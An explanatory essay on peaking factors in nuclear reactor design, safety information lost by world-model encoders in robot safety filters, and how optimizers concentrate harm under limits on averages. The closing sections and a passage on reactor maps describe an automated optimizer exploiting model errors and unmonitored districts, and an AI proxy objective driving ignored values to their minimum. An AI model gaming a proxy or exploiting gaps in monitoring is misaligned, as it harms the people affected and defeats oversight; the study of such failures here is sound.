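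The *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes an American reactor that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has certified. The reactor's design value for $F_Q$ in normal operation is 2.60.

| AP1000 | Power per meter of rod |
|---|---|
| Core average | 18.8 kW |
| Highest point in normal operation | 48.8 kW |
| Highest point in power surges and operator errors | under 73.7 kW |
| Limit to prevent melting | 73.8 kW |

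The example's peak of 45 kW/m would be acceptable in this reactor but would narrowly exceed the limit of 44.5 kW/m in the *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, which covers a larger design. Limits for normal operation must be well below the melting limit because power surges and accidents start from the normal peak.

The last two figures in the table are almost equal, but the melting limit already includes a margin. It corresponds to a calculated temperature of 2,593 °C at the center of a pellet, while fresh uranium dioxide melts at 2,804 °C. The melting point falls as the fuel ages, which shrinks the margin from 211 °C to about 18 °C after 60,000 megawatt-days per metric ton of uranium. For fuel used beyond that point, designers restrict the peak power further if necessary.

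### Boiling crisis

Water can cool a rod well even while it boils, because small bubbles form on the surface and carry heat away. If the heat flux gets too high, a film of steam covers the surface instead. Steam removes heat much less effectively, so the metal heats up quickly and may weaken or melt. This is a *boiling crisis*, which pressurized water reactor engineers call *departure from nucleate boiling*.

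A limit on $F_Q$ can't prevent it, because the heat flux that a surface can withstand depends on the water flowing past, which has absorbed heat all the way up the rod. Engineers therefore calculate, at each height, the heat flux that would cause a crisis divided by the actual heat flux. Suppose the hottest point receives 1.6 megawatts per square meter and could withstand 3.2, a ratio of 2.0. Higher up, the rod receives only 1.4, but the water is hotter and the surface can withstand only 2.5, so the ratio is about 1.8. The rod is closer to a crisis there than at its hottest point. In the AP1000, the lowest ratio is typically downstream of the hot spot.

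Designers therefore also limit the *enthalpy rise factor*, $F_{\Delta H}$, which is the total power of the hottest rod divided by that of the average rod. (Enthalpy is, roughly, the heat content of the water.) Two rods can have the same $F_Q$ of 2.5 and very different effects on the water:

- Rod A produces average total power, but its power at one height is 2.5 times its own mean.
- Rod B produces 1.4 times the average total power, and its highest point is 1.79 times its own mean.

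Water in the AP1000 warms by an average of 45 °C as it passes through the core. If it didn't mix between channels, it would warm by about 45 °C next to rods like A and 63 °C next to rods like B.

At full power, the AP1000's limit on $F_{\Delta H}$ is 1.59. The limit is looser at lower power:

$$F_{\Delta H}\le1.59\,[1+0.3(1-P)],$$

where $P$ is the fraction of full power. At half power the hottest rod may produce 1.83 times the average, but that is still less than an average rod produces at full power.

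### Nuclear and engineering factors

Some of the peak comes from the way neutrons spread through the core, and some from imperfections in the fuel and the flow. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* separates them as

$$F_Q=F_Q^N\times F_E\times F_M.$$

The *nuclear factor* $F_Q^N$ describes the power shape in a core whose pellets and rods match the design exactly. It depends on where operators put fresh and used fuel, how far they insert the control rods, and how neutron absorbers such as xenon build up. The *engineering factor* $F_E$ allows for manufacturing tolerances, such as a pellet that is slightly too dense. $F_M$ allows for errors in measuring the power shape. For the enthalpy rise, engineers must also account for uneven water flow.

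*Engineering Hot Channel Factors for Nuclear Reactor Design* (LeTourneau and Grimble, 1956) described the deviations a practical reactor was likely to have. It gave methods for estimating how each would affect the heat absorbed by the water, the temperature difference between the fuel's surface and the water, and the maximum heat flux.

*Evaluation and Selection of Hot Channel (Peaking) Factors for Research Reactor Applications* (Woodruff, 1997), written at Argonne National Laboratory, uses a similar division into three. One of Woodruff's calculations shows how a small defect can have a disproportionately large effect. If a channel between two fuel plates is 10% narrower than planned, it has less room for water, and extra friction slows that water by about 7%. The water then warms by 19% more than in a normal channel.

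### Combining the tolerances

A designer could assume that every deviation is at its worst in the same place and multiply all the factors. Woodruff compares this with a statistical combination for a small research reactor at Worcester Polytechnic Institute. Five uncertainties affect its heat flux:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Thickness of the fuel layer | 1.07 |
| Amount of uranium in a plate | 1.02 |
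| Local variation in fuel density | 1.20 |
| Measurement of total power | 1.05 |
| Calculation of the power shape | 1.10 |

Multiplying them gives 1.51. But it is unlikely that all five will be at their worst together, and the variances of independent errors add. The statistical combination is therefore

$$1+\sqrt{0.07^2+0.02^2+0.20^2+0.05^2+0.10^2}=1.24.$$

Woodruff calculates that boiling would begin at 818 kW with no hot channel factors, at 442 kW with statistically combined factors, and at 301 kW with multiplied factors. The Worcester reactor runs at only 10 kW, so it is safe whichever way the factors are combined. A similar reactor designed for 400 kW would pass with statistically combined factors but fail with multiplied ones.

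Woodruff recommends the statistical method except for the formula that predicts how well water removes heat, which may be wrong by 20%. Woodruff treats this error as a bias and multiplies by the full 1.20. If a formula is wrong in the same direction everywhere, its errors in different parts of the core won't cancel out.

Woodruff also criticizes the safety documents for research reactors, which used a variety of factors, often with little justification. There seemed to be no generally accepted way to choose them. Even the largest factor in the table has an uncertain basis. Manufacturers check the fuel's density with X-rays, and in this example the density in any spot 2 mm across must be within 20% of the average. That measurement is a coarse variable too, because it can't show whether all the fuel particles in a spot are clumped on one side. An instrument with a smaller spot would need a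 looser tolerance for the same fuel. Woodruff writes that the reasons for this spot size and tolerance seem to have been lost.

### The 95/95 criterion

No finite factor can exclude every combination of errors, so regulators have to decide how much certainty is enough. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2007), a guide for staff who review reactor applications, accepts a design if there is at least a 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level, that the hottest rod will not have a boiling crisis. This must hold in normal operation and during the disturbances a plant is likely to experience in its lifetime.

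The probability allows for variation in things like flow and manufacturing, and the confidence level allows for the limited data from which engineers estimate that variation. If they draw 59 random combinations of errors from the right distributions and find no crisis in any of them, that is enough for 95/95, because $0.95^{59}\approx0.048$, which is below 0.05. This is the same calculation that bounded the harm in a subgroup with no observed failures.

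For the AP1000, engineers express the criterion as a minimum ratio of the heat flux that would cause a crisis to the actual heat flux. A minimum of 1 would be enough if they knew everything exactly. They raise it to 1.14 to cover errors in the formula that predicts the crisis, then to 1.21–1.25 to cover uncertainties in power, flow, temperature and manufacturing. Their safety analyses use an even higher limit, partly because rods can bend and narrow the channels between them. At normal full power, the lowest calculated ratio is 2.74, so the reactor usually runs far from the point where the 5% would matter.

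The criterion protects the hottest rod but does not limit how many rods may be in danger. If 100 rods were all exactly at the limit and their errors were independent, five would have a crisis on average. The NRC also accepts a criterion that requires at least 99.9% of rods to avoid a crisis. The U.S. EPR has 241 assemblies with 265 rods each, so this would allow about 64 rods to have a crisis. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a review of a method from the reactor developer NuScale, notes that designers typically use the 95/95 criterion for pressurized water reactors and the 99.9% one for boiling water reactors.

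Neither is a limit on harm to people. The AP1000's designers accept that a very small number of rods may fail, because the plant can clean up what leaks from them. Regulators limit the risk to the public separately.

### Finding the hottest rod in a model of averages

To use any of these limits, engineers need the power of individual rods, but the standard computer models of a whole core average over much larger blocks. Dall’Osso (2025), in *Assembly Rehomogenization Methods for Reactor Analysis*, explains how they recover the detail:

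1. They simulate each type of fuel assembly in detail, as if identical assemblies surrounded it. This gives the relative power of each rod, and average properties for the assembly as a whole.
2. They simulate the whole core, treating each assembly as one or a few uniform blocks with those average properties. This gives a smooth map of power.
3. They multiply the smooth map by the detailed pattern for each assembly.

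Suppose an assembly produces 1.40 times the average power, the smooth map is 5% higher at one rod's position than the assembly's average, and that rod produces 8% more than its neighbors in the detailed pattern. The rod's estimated power is $1.40\times1.05\times1.08=1.588$ times the average, just below the AP1000's limit of 1.59.

Reconstruction can be accurate enough for this purpose. *SIMULATE-3 Pin Power Reconstruction Applied to Seabrook Station* found that reconstructed rod powers agreed well with those from a fine-grid model of a quarter of a real plant's core. In a two-dimensional test of a very small reactor, *Transient Multiphysics Simulations with Pin Power Reconstruction* reports a typical error of 0.6% and a maximum of 2.3% for any rod. But with an error of 2.3%, the true factor for the rod in the example could be 1.62, which is over its limit.

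Errors are larger where an assembly's real neighbors differ from the identical ones in the detailed simulation. Lippens reports errors of up to 15% in the average properties, which determine how often neutrons react with the fuel. A related problem occurs at the edge of the core, where assemblies border a *reflector*, which sends escaping neutrons back. In *An Advanced Computational Scheme for the Optimization of 2D Radial Reflectors* (2014), a poorly modeled reflector made the calculated power 19.1% too low in one assembly and 17.6% too high in another, and multiplying by a perfect rod pattern would not have corrected either error.

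A model can also get the averages right because its errors happen to cancel. In *Modal methods for rehomogenization of nodal cross sections*, Gamarino argues that the standard approach relies on such cancellation, and therefore warns analysts not to judge improvements only by the average power of assemblies and the core's overall neutron balance.

Engineers can correct each assembly's properties for its actual neighbors, or use smaller cells near the boundaries between assemblies. They are also developing models that simulate every rod directly. These models still average over the inside of each rod, so Nguyen and Kim (2018) propose a way to reconstruct the power at different points within it.

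Models of the cooling water are also most detailed where the danger is greatest. NuScale's method simulates every channel in one assembly, merges some channels in the assemblies next to it, and treats each assembly farther out as a single channel. The NRC's reviewers found that the height of the model's cells affected the power at which it predicted a crisis, and they considered a 1% allowance necessary. NuScale then showed that its chosen cells gave answers that were cautious by about 1% in every case it sampled, so the reviewers didn't require a further allowance.

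### Checking the factors in a running reactor

A design calculation can't show that the fuel is behaving as planned, so operators measure the power shape throughout a reactor's life. In the AP1000, 42 of the 157 fuel assemblies each contain a string of detectors. Software combines their readings with calculated constants to produce a map of the estimated power everywhere in the core, which it can update in less than a minute. Operators review a map at least once a month.

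The automatic shutdown system also uses four detectors outside the reactor vessel, each with one reading for the upper half of the core and one for the lower half. These eight readings cannot reveal a single hot rod, so engineers use the detailed map to calibrate them. An alarm goes off if one quarter of the core begins to produce more power than the others. The alarm matters because the hot channel factors include no allowance for unexpected imbalances of this kind.

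The map also needs testing, since it fills in most of the core by calculation. The U.S. EPR's developers tested it with data from operating reactors by leaving out one detector at a time, recalculating the map, and checking how much the estimate at that location changed. This is a good test of places that can hold a detector, but 89 of the U.S. EPR's 241 assemblies have control rods in all the tubes that detectors would use, so the developers have to infer the map's accuracy there. For differences between fuel rods in the same assembly, they rely on laboratory experiments with small arrays of rods.

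A plant's *technical specifications*, the operating rules attached to its license, set out what operators must do when a measurement is too high. The rules that Westinghouse (2013) describes require operators to reduce power if $F_Q$ exceeds its limit. If $F_Q$ is 3% too high, reducing power by 3% brings the hottest point back to its permitted power, provided that the shape of the power distribution stays the same. Under a newer version of the rules, operators can instead accept tighter limits on the control rods and on the difference in power between the top and bottom of the core. A sample specification from Westinghouse requires a check of $F_Q$ after every 31 days' worth of full-power operation, or at an interval that the plant sets under an approved program.

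### What makes a peaking factor reliable

The city with 100 water districts could use a peaking factor too. Its specification limits the mean to 10 units and harm begins above 50, so the limit would protect everyone if no district could exceed five times the mean. But in the city with one bad district, that district was at about 45 times the mean, and nothing in the model prevented that.

In a reactor, physics and operating rules prevent such extremes. Neutrons travel between neighboring rods and smooth out differences in power, while limits on the control rods exclude the most uneven power distributions. Engineers understand these processes well enough to calculate the worst permitted distribution, and they keep measuring to check whether the real one has drifted from it.

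Reactor designers can still fail to foresee an effect. In several operating reactors, fuel pellets shrank and left gaps in the rods, which raised the power of the fuel nearby. Designers added another factor to cover these power spikes. Better manufacturing has since largely eliminated the gaps, so the U.S. EPR's developers set that factor to 1.

The method also benefits because neutrons don't respond to where the detectors are. A mistake in the map may hide a hot spot, but nothing in the core pushes power toward the places where the map is wrong. An automated controller that maximized the power allowed by the *estimated* $F_Q$ could push power toward those places, because any arrangement whose true peak the map underestimated would appear to allow more power.

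## What safety information do learned world models lose?

Reactor designers choose which quantities their models keep, so they can calculate how far a hot spot might exceed the average. Training determines what a learned world model keeps, and it can drop a fact that matters for safety without making the model's predictions worse.

### From images to a latent state

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. A neural network called an *encoder* compresses the image into a *latent state*, often a few hundred numbers that represent the current situation. Another network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action, so a planner can compare many courses of action without computing images. Many designs also include a *decoder*, which turns latent states back into images. Developers train such a model to predict latent states and reproduce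 the images.

A *latent safety filter* uses the same compressed state to check a robot's actions. Developers train a classifier to recognize latent states in which something has gone wrong, then use the world model to work out which actions lead to those states. When a proposed action looks too risky, the filter replaces it with a fallback. These filters are useful for hazards that are hard to define with equations, such as spilling a drink.

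Nothing in the basic training refers to safety, though. An obstacle that covers 20 of an image's 50,176 pixels makes up 0.04% of the picture, so a model can reproduce images well without it. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) notes that irrelevant detail can dominate this kind of training, and proposes a method without a decoder. But other models trained without reproducing images lose detail too. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) describes decoders trained afterwards on the latent states of several models. For two of the models, the reconstructed images had the right overall layout but blurred or distorted parts of the robot and the objects around it. (A better decoder might still have recovered those details.)

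Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that a world model can predict perfectly while losing everything a controller needs. A simple version of their argument uses a system with two quantities. The first, like the tilt of a falling pole, doubles at every step unless the controller corrects it, and the second halves. If the encoder keeps only the second, the next latent state is always half the current one, apart from the known effect of the controller's action, so the prediction error is zero. Developers usually require latent states to stay spread out, so that the encoder can't give every image the same latent state, but the second quantity varies enough to meet that requirement. A controller that receives only this latent state can't keep the pole up, because it has no information about the tilt.

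Toso and colleagues add a training task in which the model must work out the robot's actions from the first and last latent states of a sequence. For linear systems, they prove that if the model recovers the actions exactly, its encoder must keep everything the actions can change within that time. The encoder may still drop a hazard that the robot's actions don't change.

### Missing from the sensors or dropped by the encoder

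Let $g(x)$ be the sensor readings in the concrete state $x$, and let $E$ be the encoder, so the latent state is $\Phi(x)=E(g(x))$. A safe state $x$ and a harmful state $x'$ can share a latent state in two ways. If $g(x)=g(x')$, the sensors can't distinguish them, so no encoder can either. If the readings differ but $E$ maps them to the same value, the encoder has discarded the difference, and a different encoder could preserve it. An engineer who finds such a pair needs to know which case it is before choosing between adding a sensor and retraining the encoder.

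The survey *Towards Safe World Models*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, classifies world-model failures by the stage where the first error arises: observations, internal state, prediction, planning, action or feedback. Both kinds of loss can cause errors in the internal state even when the sensors work. Wang and colleagues warn that a feature irrelevant to a robot's reward may still matter for safety, and they find little direct research on how compression affects the safety of world models.

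### Wax on a hot plate

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, tested a case where the missing information was temperature. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate, and a safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. An ordinary camera shows when wax has melted but not how hot it is, while an infrared camera measures its temperature. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 runs with both cameras and used the infrared images to label each moment as safe or unsafe. They trained one filter on ordinary images alone and another on both kinds.

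The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 of its trials, but the camera-only filter left it on the hot plate in 17 of its 20 (85%).

In a simulation of such a failure, a vehicle starts on a hot plate and must leave before it burns, but the camera shows the burn only after the vehicle has left. The filter trained with infrared drove the vehicle off in time. The camera-only filter kept it on the plate, where it burned. Its classifier had found failures only in images of the vehicle off the plate, so keeping the vehicle there prevented any image of a burned vehicle.

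### Testing for the missing information

Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an *estimation gap*, meaning that the latent state doesn't show whether the current situation is safe. To detect such gaps, they estimate the *mutual information* between the observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$:

$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X).$$

Here $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and $H(Y\mid X)$ measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing their difference by $H(Y)$ gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes.

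| Input | Share of uncertainty removed, wax | Accuracy, wax | Share of uncertainty removed, vehicle | Accuracy, vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.182 | 0.864 |
| Infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.909 | 0.982 |
| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.903 | 0.981 |

High accuracy, such as 87%, can be easy to achieve when most moments are safe. If 85% of moments are safe, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 85% of the time but doesn't reduce uncertainty about which moments are unsafe. Measuring accuracy separately on safe and unsafe moments and averaging the two corrects for this, and it lowers the camera's score for the vehicle from 0.864 to 0.738.

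Kim and colleagues obtain the estimate by training a simple classifier on the encoder's output, so it is only a lower bound. A low value doesn't show whether the camera or the encoder lost the information. The figures for wax come from only four test runs.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

The 2026 revision of the study adds a *prediction gap*, in which the latent state shows a failure after it happens but can't be used to predict it. For example, a robot tilts an opaque bottle that may contain rice. Spilled rice is visible to a camera, but before a spill, a full bottle looks the same as an empty one. A second world model received touch-sensor data as well as camera images.

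The test for this gap starts the model from a recorded moment, has it predict 16 steps without new observations, and compares the predicted outcome with the real one. For rice, the camera-only model was right 98.2% of the time and the model with touch 98.5%. The two must have disagreed in only about 1% of cases, but in those cases the model with touch was right three times out of four.

Kim and colleagues found a remedy for each gap, and both have drawbacks. For the wax, they trained a model that received only ordinary images but had to reproduce the infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera on the robot. The extra training couldn't add information to the camera's images, and the share of uncertainty removed was still only 0.15. But the model predicted the effect of lifting the pan much better, so the filter chose the right action but timed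 it imprecisely. On a scale where the wax becomes unsafe at 0.75, it intervened at 0.52 on average, compared with 0.70 for the filter with infrared, and its timing varied almost three times as much.

For the rice, they used *conformal calibration*, which sets a filter's threshold from recorded failures. They recorded 50 spills and noted the highest spill probability the model had predicted for each. The filter blocks any action whose predicted spill probability is at or above the sixth-lowest of these 50 values. If a new spill comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its predicted probability is equally likely to take any rank among the 51, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most $6/51$, or 11.8%.

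The camera-only model had assigned very low probabilities to some real spills, so its threshold had to be 2%, compared with 24% for the model with touch. Calibration made the two filters about equally safe. With full bottles, both let the robot pour in 7 of 50 trials, close to the intended rate. But the camera-only filter also blocked most harmless pours, allowing only 9 of 50 with empty bottles, compared with 30 of 50 for the filter with touch.

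### The fiber defect

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) works out when a proof about latent states also holds for the physical system. The paper calls the cell $\Phi^{-1}(z)$ of a latent value $z$ a *fiber*.

Let $h(x)$ be a safety function that is negative when the state is unsafe. Choose a reference state $x_z$ in each fiber. The *fiber defect* is the most by which safety can fall below that reference within the fiber, counting only states the system can reach:

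$$D(z)=\sup_{x\in\Phi^{-1}(z)}\big(h(x_z)-h(x)\big).$$

Suppose a cart balancing a pole must stay within 2 meters of the center of its track, and its safety is $h=1-|p|/2$, where $p$ is its position in meters from the center. The safety is 0.9 at 0.2 meters and 0.3 at 1.4 meters. If these two positions share a latent value and the first is the reference, the defect is at least 0.6.

Earlier work had dealt with a different error. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, accept only latent values to which no unsafe state maps, which is the all-states-safe rule, and add a margin for errors in the latent model's predictions. Mootz and colleagues make the loss within each fiber explicit as a second margin. If a barrier function on the latent state never overstates the safety of the reference states, then

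$$h(x(t)) \;\ge\; -\Big(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha}+\bar D\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest error in the predicted motion of the latent state, $L$ is the barrier's steepest slope, $\alpha$ sets how fast the barrier may fall, and $\bar D$ is the largest fiber defect. Because this lower limit is below zero, an engineer has to build both margins into the barrier to guarantee safety.

The second margin can be infinite even when the first is zero. Suppose an encoder keeps only the angle and angular speed of the cart's pole. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or speed, so the latent model can be exact. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with the same pole angle but different cart positions and speeds. The latent states and control inputs were identical throughout, yet one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other at the opposite end after 9.0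 seconds. No monitor that receives only those latent states and inputs could have distinguished the runs.

This also limits filters that rely on prediction errors. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, make a filter more cautious when observed latent states differ from predicted ones, which helps when the world model is too optimistic. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) reports that planning for the worst plausible latent states improved safety even when partial observation and an approximate model were the only sources of uncertainty. But the cart's latent states always match their predictions, so a filter like Cao and Bansal's would not become more cautious.

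A hidden quantity is less of a problem if it decays on its own. In another of Mootz and colleagues' examples, the latent barrier is always 0.5 while a hidden quantity decays at a rate $a$. True safety can fall to 0.1 with $a=0.8$, and to the edge of the safe set with $a=0.5$. For linear systems that meet certain conditions, the margin is finite exactly when every hidden quantity that affects safety decays like this. Engineers can check this before they train a controller.

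Mootz and colleagues then trained 60 encoders to compress the cart's four state variables into two numbers. Half of them also had to let a simple formula recover the cart's position. These had a higher average prediction error (1.29 compared with 0.96), so a developer who compared prediction errors might have picked the wrong group. Their median fiber defect was 0.032, or about 6 centimeters of cart position, compared with 0.803, or about 1.6 meters, for the ordinary encoders. The estimated margins left some usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra task, but for none of the 29 ordinary encoders that Mootz and colleagues could assess. They excluded one ordinary encoder because it let the cart leave the track. The other 59 encoders all kept the cart on the track, so the two groups differed in what an engineer could hope to prove about them. The estimates come from samples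 and don't prove that any of the encoders is safe.

### Counting the overlap

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state and a safety function, but developers often have only recorded actions with a label for each outcome. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) therefore uses a measure that needs only these labels. It calls a fiber *contaminated* for an action if the action is safe from some states in the fiber and hazardous from others. Any filter that uses only the latent state and the action is wrong about at least one state in such a fiber.

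Recorded latent states are almost never exactly equal, so contaminated fibers don't show up directly in the data. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian instead group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of recorded safe actions whose cell also contains a recorded hazard.

This is the least that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse if it is to accept no recorded hazard. Let cell $j$ contain $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ hazards. The filter has to refuse every cell with $b_j\ge1$, and all the safe actions in it, so the share of safe actions it refuses is at least

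$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

A filter that refuses only those cells refuses exactly this share.

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 8 |

Here the filter must refuse B and C, so the overlap is $50/100$, or 50%. If it could accept two of the ten hazards, it would need to refuse only C, which contains 20% of the safe actions.

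The result depends on the size of the cells. If B consists of one part with 28 safe actions and another with 2 safe actions and both hazards, splitting B into those parts lowers the overlap to 22%. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. So the measure is useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but a low value doesn't show that a filter is safe.

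### Three ways to use safety labels

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulated maze. A planner pushes a ball toward a goal, and a block is placed at random in the maze. The block is visible to the camera but can't be inferred from the ball's position and speed. An action is hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. When the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes.

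The first design trains the world model without safety labels, then adds a classifier that uses the model's latent state. The second includes the labels in the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the labels. Conformal calibration set each filter to accept at most 2% of hazards.

| | Classifier added | Labels in world model | Separate encoder |
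|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards from the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The filters refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap might suggest, because their classifiers can make different decisions within a cell.

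To test whether each encoder kept information about the block, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. The same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The world model's original encoder gave both scenes practically the same latent state, and the filter using that encoder refused both in 484 pairs and accepted both in the other 116. The filter with the separate encoder got both scenes right in 86% of pairs.

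The camera images contained the block, so the original encoder must have discarded it. It probably did so because the block never moves, so the model can predict most of the ball's motion, and reconstruct most of its pushes, without it. The original encoder had room for the block, since its latent state has 192 numbers and the separate encoder's has only 20. It had even been trained on the task that Toso and colleagues recommend.

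Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball touching a wall and 11% with it touching the block. The separate encoder's filter reduced these to 6% and 1%. With the other two filters, the ball touched walls less often, partly because they often stopped it altogether. These results come from one maze and one world model, and the refusal rates also depend on how well each classifier learned. When given the true state, including the block's position, the same kind of classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than with the separate encoder.

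### What the 2% covers

The conformal guarantee holds for any encoder and classifier, even a bad one, as long as developers fix both before calibration. A bad classifier usually just refuses more of the safe actions. In the maze, the threshold was the eleventh-lowest score among 598 recorded hazards, so a new hazard from the same source has at most an $11/599$ chance of getting through, or about 1.8%.

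That probability is an average over all hazards, most of which involved walls. The filter on the original latent state met its overall target but accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. Wang and colleagues warn that calibration over a whole data set can miss rare, dangerous cases, and they recommend checking each type of hazard separately. Developers could set a separate threshold for blocks only if they had thought of blocks beforehand, and the same problem arises with subgroups that nobody has named.

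The guarantee also applies to only one hazardous proposal at a time. If each hazard independently had a 2% chance of being accepted, a planner that proposed 35 of them would have about an even chance of getting at least one accepted. A stricter limit on the chance of acceptance requires more recorded failures, at least 49 for a limit of 2% and 999 for 0.1%. Developers can collect that many failures in a simulated maze, but they could hardly collect that many accidents that injure people.

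Refusing an action protects the ball only if braking instead is safe. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian checked 2,500 simulated stops and found no contact afterward, but a car on a highway may have no equally safe fallback.

Finally, the 2% guarantee holds only if new hazards resemble the recorded ones, which came from random actions. A planner chooses the actions that score best in its world model, so it may cause different kinds of hazards, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

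## What does an optimizer do with a limit on an aggregate?

In most of the examples so far, the harm was missing from the model by accident. An *optimizer* is any program, company or person that searches for the best-scoring option the rules allow, as the planner in the maze did. When a rule limits only an aggregate, the best-scoring option often concentrates the harm.

### Saving money on water treatment

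Suppose a company supplies the city's 100 water districts and saves money by treating the water less. Each unit of contaminant it leaves in a district's water saves it between $1,000 and $1,010 a day, with the rates spaced evenly across the districts. No district can exceed 400 units, and the specification requires a mean of at most 10, so the levels can add up to 1,000. Harm still begins above 50. If $x_i$ is the level in district $i$ and $r_i$ is the saving per unit there, the company's problem is

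$$\max \sum_i r_i x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i \le 1000,\quad 0\le x_i\le 400.$$

The solution fills the districts with the highest savings first. Two districts get 400 units, one gets 200, and the other 97 get none.

| Plan | Saving per day | Districts above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units in every district | $1,005,000 | 0 |
| 50 units in each of 20 districts | $1,009,040 | 0 |
| 400, 400 and 200 units in three districts | $1,009,920 | 3 |

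The harmful plan saves only about $880 a day more than the best harmless one, a difference of less than a tenth of a percent. An optimizer still chooses it because nothing in its objective penalizes the harm.

There is always an optimal plan in which at most one district's level is strictly between 0 and 400. If two districts are between those bounds and their savings per unit differ, the company can save more by moving a unit of contaminant from the district with the lower saving to the one with the higher saving. The mean stays the same, so the original plan wasn't optimal. If the two savings are equal, the company can keep moving contaminant from one district to the other, without changing the total saving, until one of them reaches 0 or 400.

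This follows from a general fact about *linear programs*, which are optimization problems with a linear objective and linear limits. With $m$ limits on totals, some optimum leaves at most $m$ variables strictly between their own bounds. Adding districts doesn't prevent this. In a city with 10,000 districts and the same limit on the mean, the optimum puts 250 of them at 400 units.

Adding limits can lower the worst level but expose more districts to harmful water. If the specification limits the mean in each of ten zones of ten districts, the optimum has one district at 100 units in each zone. The worst level falls from 400 to 100, but the number of districts with harmful water rises from three to ten. Zones protect everyone only if they contain five districts or fewer, because no district can then exceed 50 units, five times the limit of 10.

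### When the harm spreads out

These extremes depend on each unit in a district saving the same amount. Removing the last traces of a contaminant usually costs more per unit than removing the bulk of it, so each further unit left in the water saves less. (Economists call such treatment costs *convex*.) If each unit in a district saves $1 less than the one before, the company does best when one more unit would save the same amount in every district. The levels then range from 5 to 15, which is safe for everybody.

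That favorable result holds only if the districts are similar. If the savings on the first unit range from $1,000 to $2,000 across districts, the optimum leaves 86 districts clean and puts 137 units in the worst one. Nine districts exceed 50 units, three times as many as with constant savings.

The pattern depends on how the company saves money. If it saves a fixed sum for each district it leaves untreated, and untreated water has 52 units, it will leave 19 districts untreated, the most the limit on the mean allows.

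A limit of 50 units in each district prevents all of this. With constant savings, the company then chooses the second plan in the table, with 20 districts at exactly 50. But that plan has no safety margin, so if the meters read 5% too low, all 20 districts have harmful water.

### Goodhart's law

Before the company took over, the city's records might have shown that no district ever exceeded 30 units on a day when the mean was below 10. This pattern held only while nobody gained by breaking it, though an analyst could reasonably have concluded from the records that a limit on the mean protects everyone. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control, which is now known as *Goodhart's law*.

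*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of it for AI systems whose objective leaves something out. In the paper's model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so an agent at the limit can increase one attribute only by giving up some of another. The agent's objective, the *proxy*, increases with $J$ of the attributes and ignores the rest. The agent improves the proxy step by step and eventually gets as close to its maximum as the world allows.

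If the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its minimum. The reason is similar to the one in the two-district argument. If an ignored attribute were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each amount is 5. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality raises both to about 7.1 and leaves nothing for diversity or well-being, so utility is about 14.

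Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that utility can fall below any level if two more conditions hold. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which is typical when attributes have diminishing returns. Second, at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the water city, nothing can exceed 400 units, so the damage is limited.

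The harm can still be large if the inspector leaves districts out. Suppose the limit on the mean covers only 90 of the 100 districts. The company puts 400 units in each of the ten unmonitored districts, and 400, 400 and 100 in three monitored ones. The reported mean is 10, the true mean is 49, and 13 districts have harmful water.

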